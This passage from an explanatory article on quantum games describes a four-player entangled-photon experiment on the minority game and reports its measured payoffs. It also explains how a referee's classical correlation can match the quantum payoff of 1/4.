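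*Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* (Milchtaich, 2025) also locates the quantum advantage in games of incomplete information. Agents in the restaurant game receive no private information, so entanglement cannot help them in this way. It might if each agent privately knew which restaurants were within walking distance that day, but none of the quantum papers on the Kolkata game studies this version.

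### A laboratory test

The closest experiment used the two-sided minority game. Schmid, Flitney and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental implementation of a four-player quantum game*, gave each player one of four entangled photons, whose polarisation stood for the player's choice. A player wins by being the only one on its side. If all four choose at random, each wins with probability 1/8. The best quantum strategy would ideally raise this to 1/4, because it removes every outcome in which nobody wins.

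The measured payoff was 0.206, with an error of 0.009. The shortfall from 0.25 is consistent with the state's fidelity of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect. When the experimenters used two separate entangled pairs instead of a four-way entangled state, the best payoff fell to 0.125, the same as choosing at random. They set the strategies by turning optical plates, and counted only the cases in which a photon arrived at each of the four outputs.

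*Equivalence between Bell inequalities and quantum Minority game* (Flitney, Schlosshauer and colleagues, 2008) showed that for a family of such states, the strategies with the highest payoff also violate a Bell inequality the most. Shared classical randomness cannot violate a Bell inequality, so this is evidence that the photons' correlations are quantum. But testing the inequality requires each observer to choose between two measurements, and the game uses only one. A referee can give every player an expected payoff of exactly 1/4 by picking one of the four at random and privately telling that player to choose one side and the other three to choose the opposite side. No player gains by disobeying, because switching sides would produce either an even split or a unanimous choice, and nobody wins in either case.
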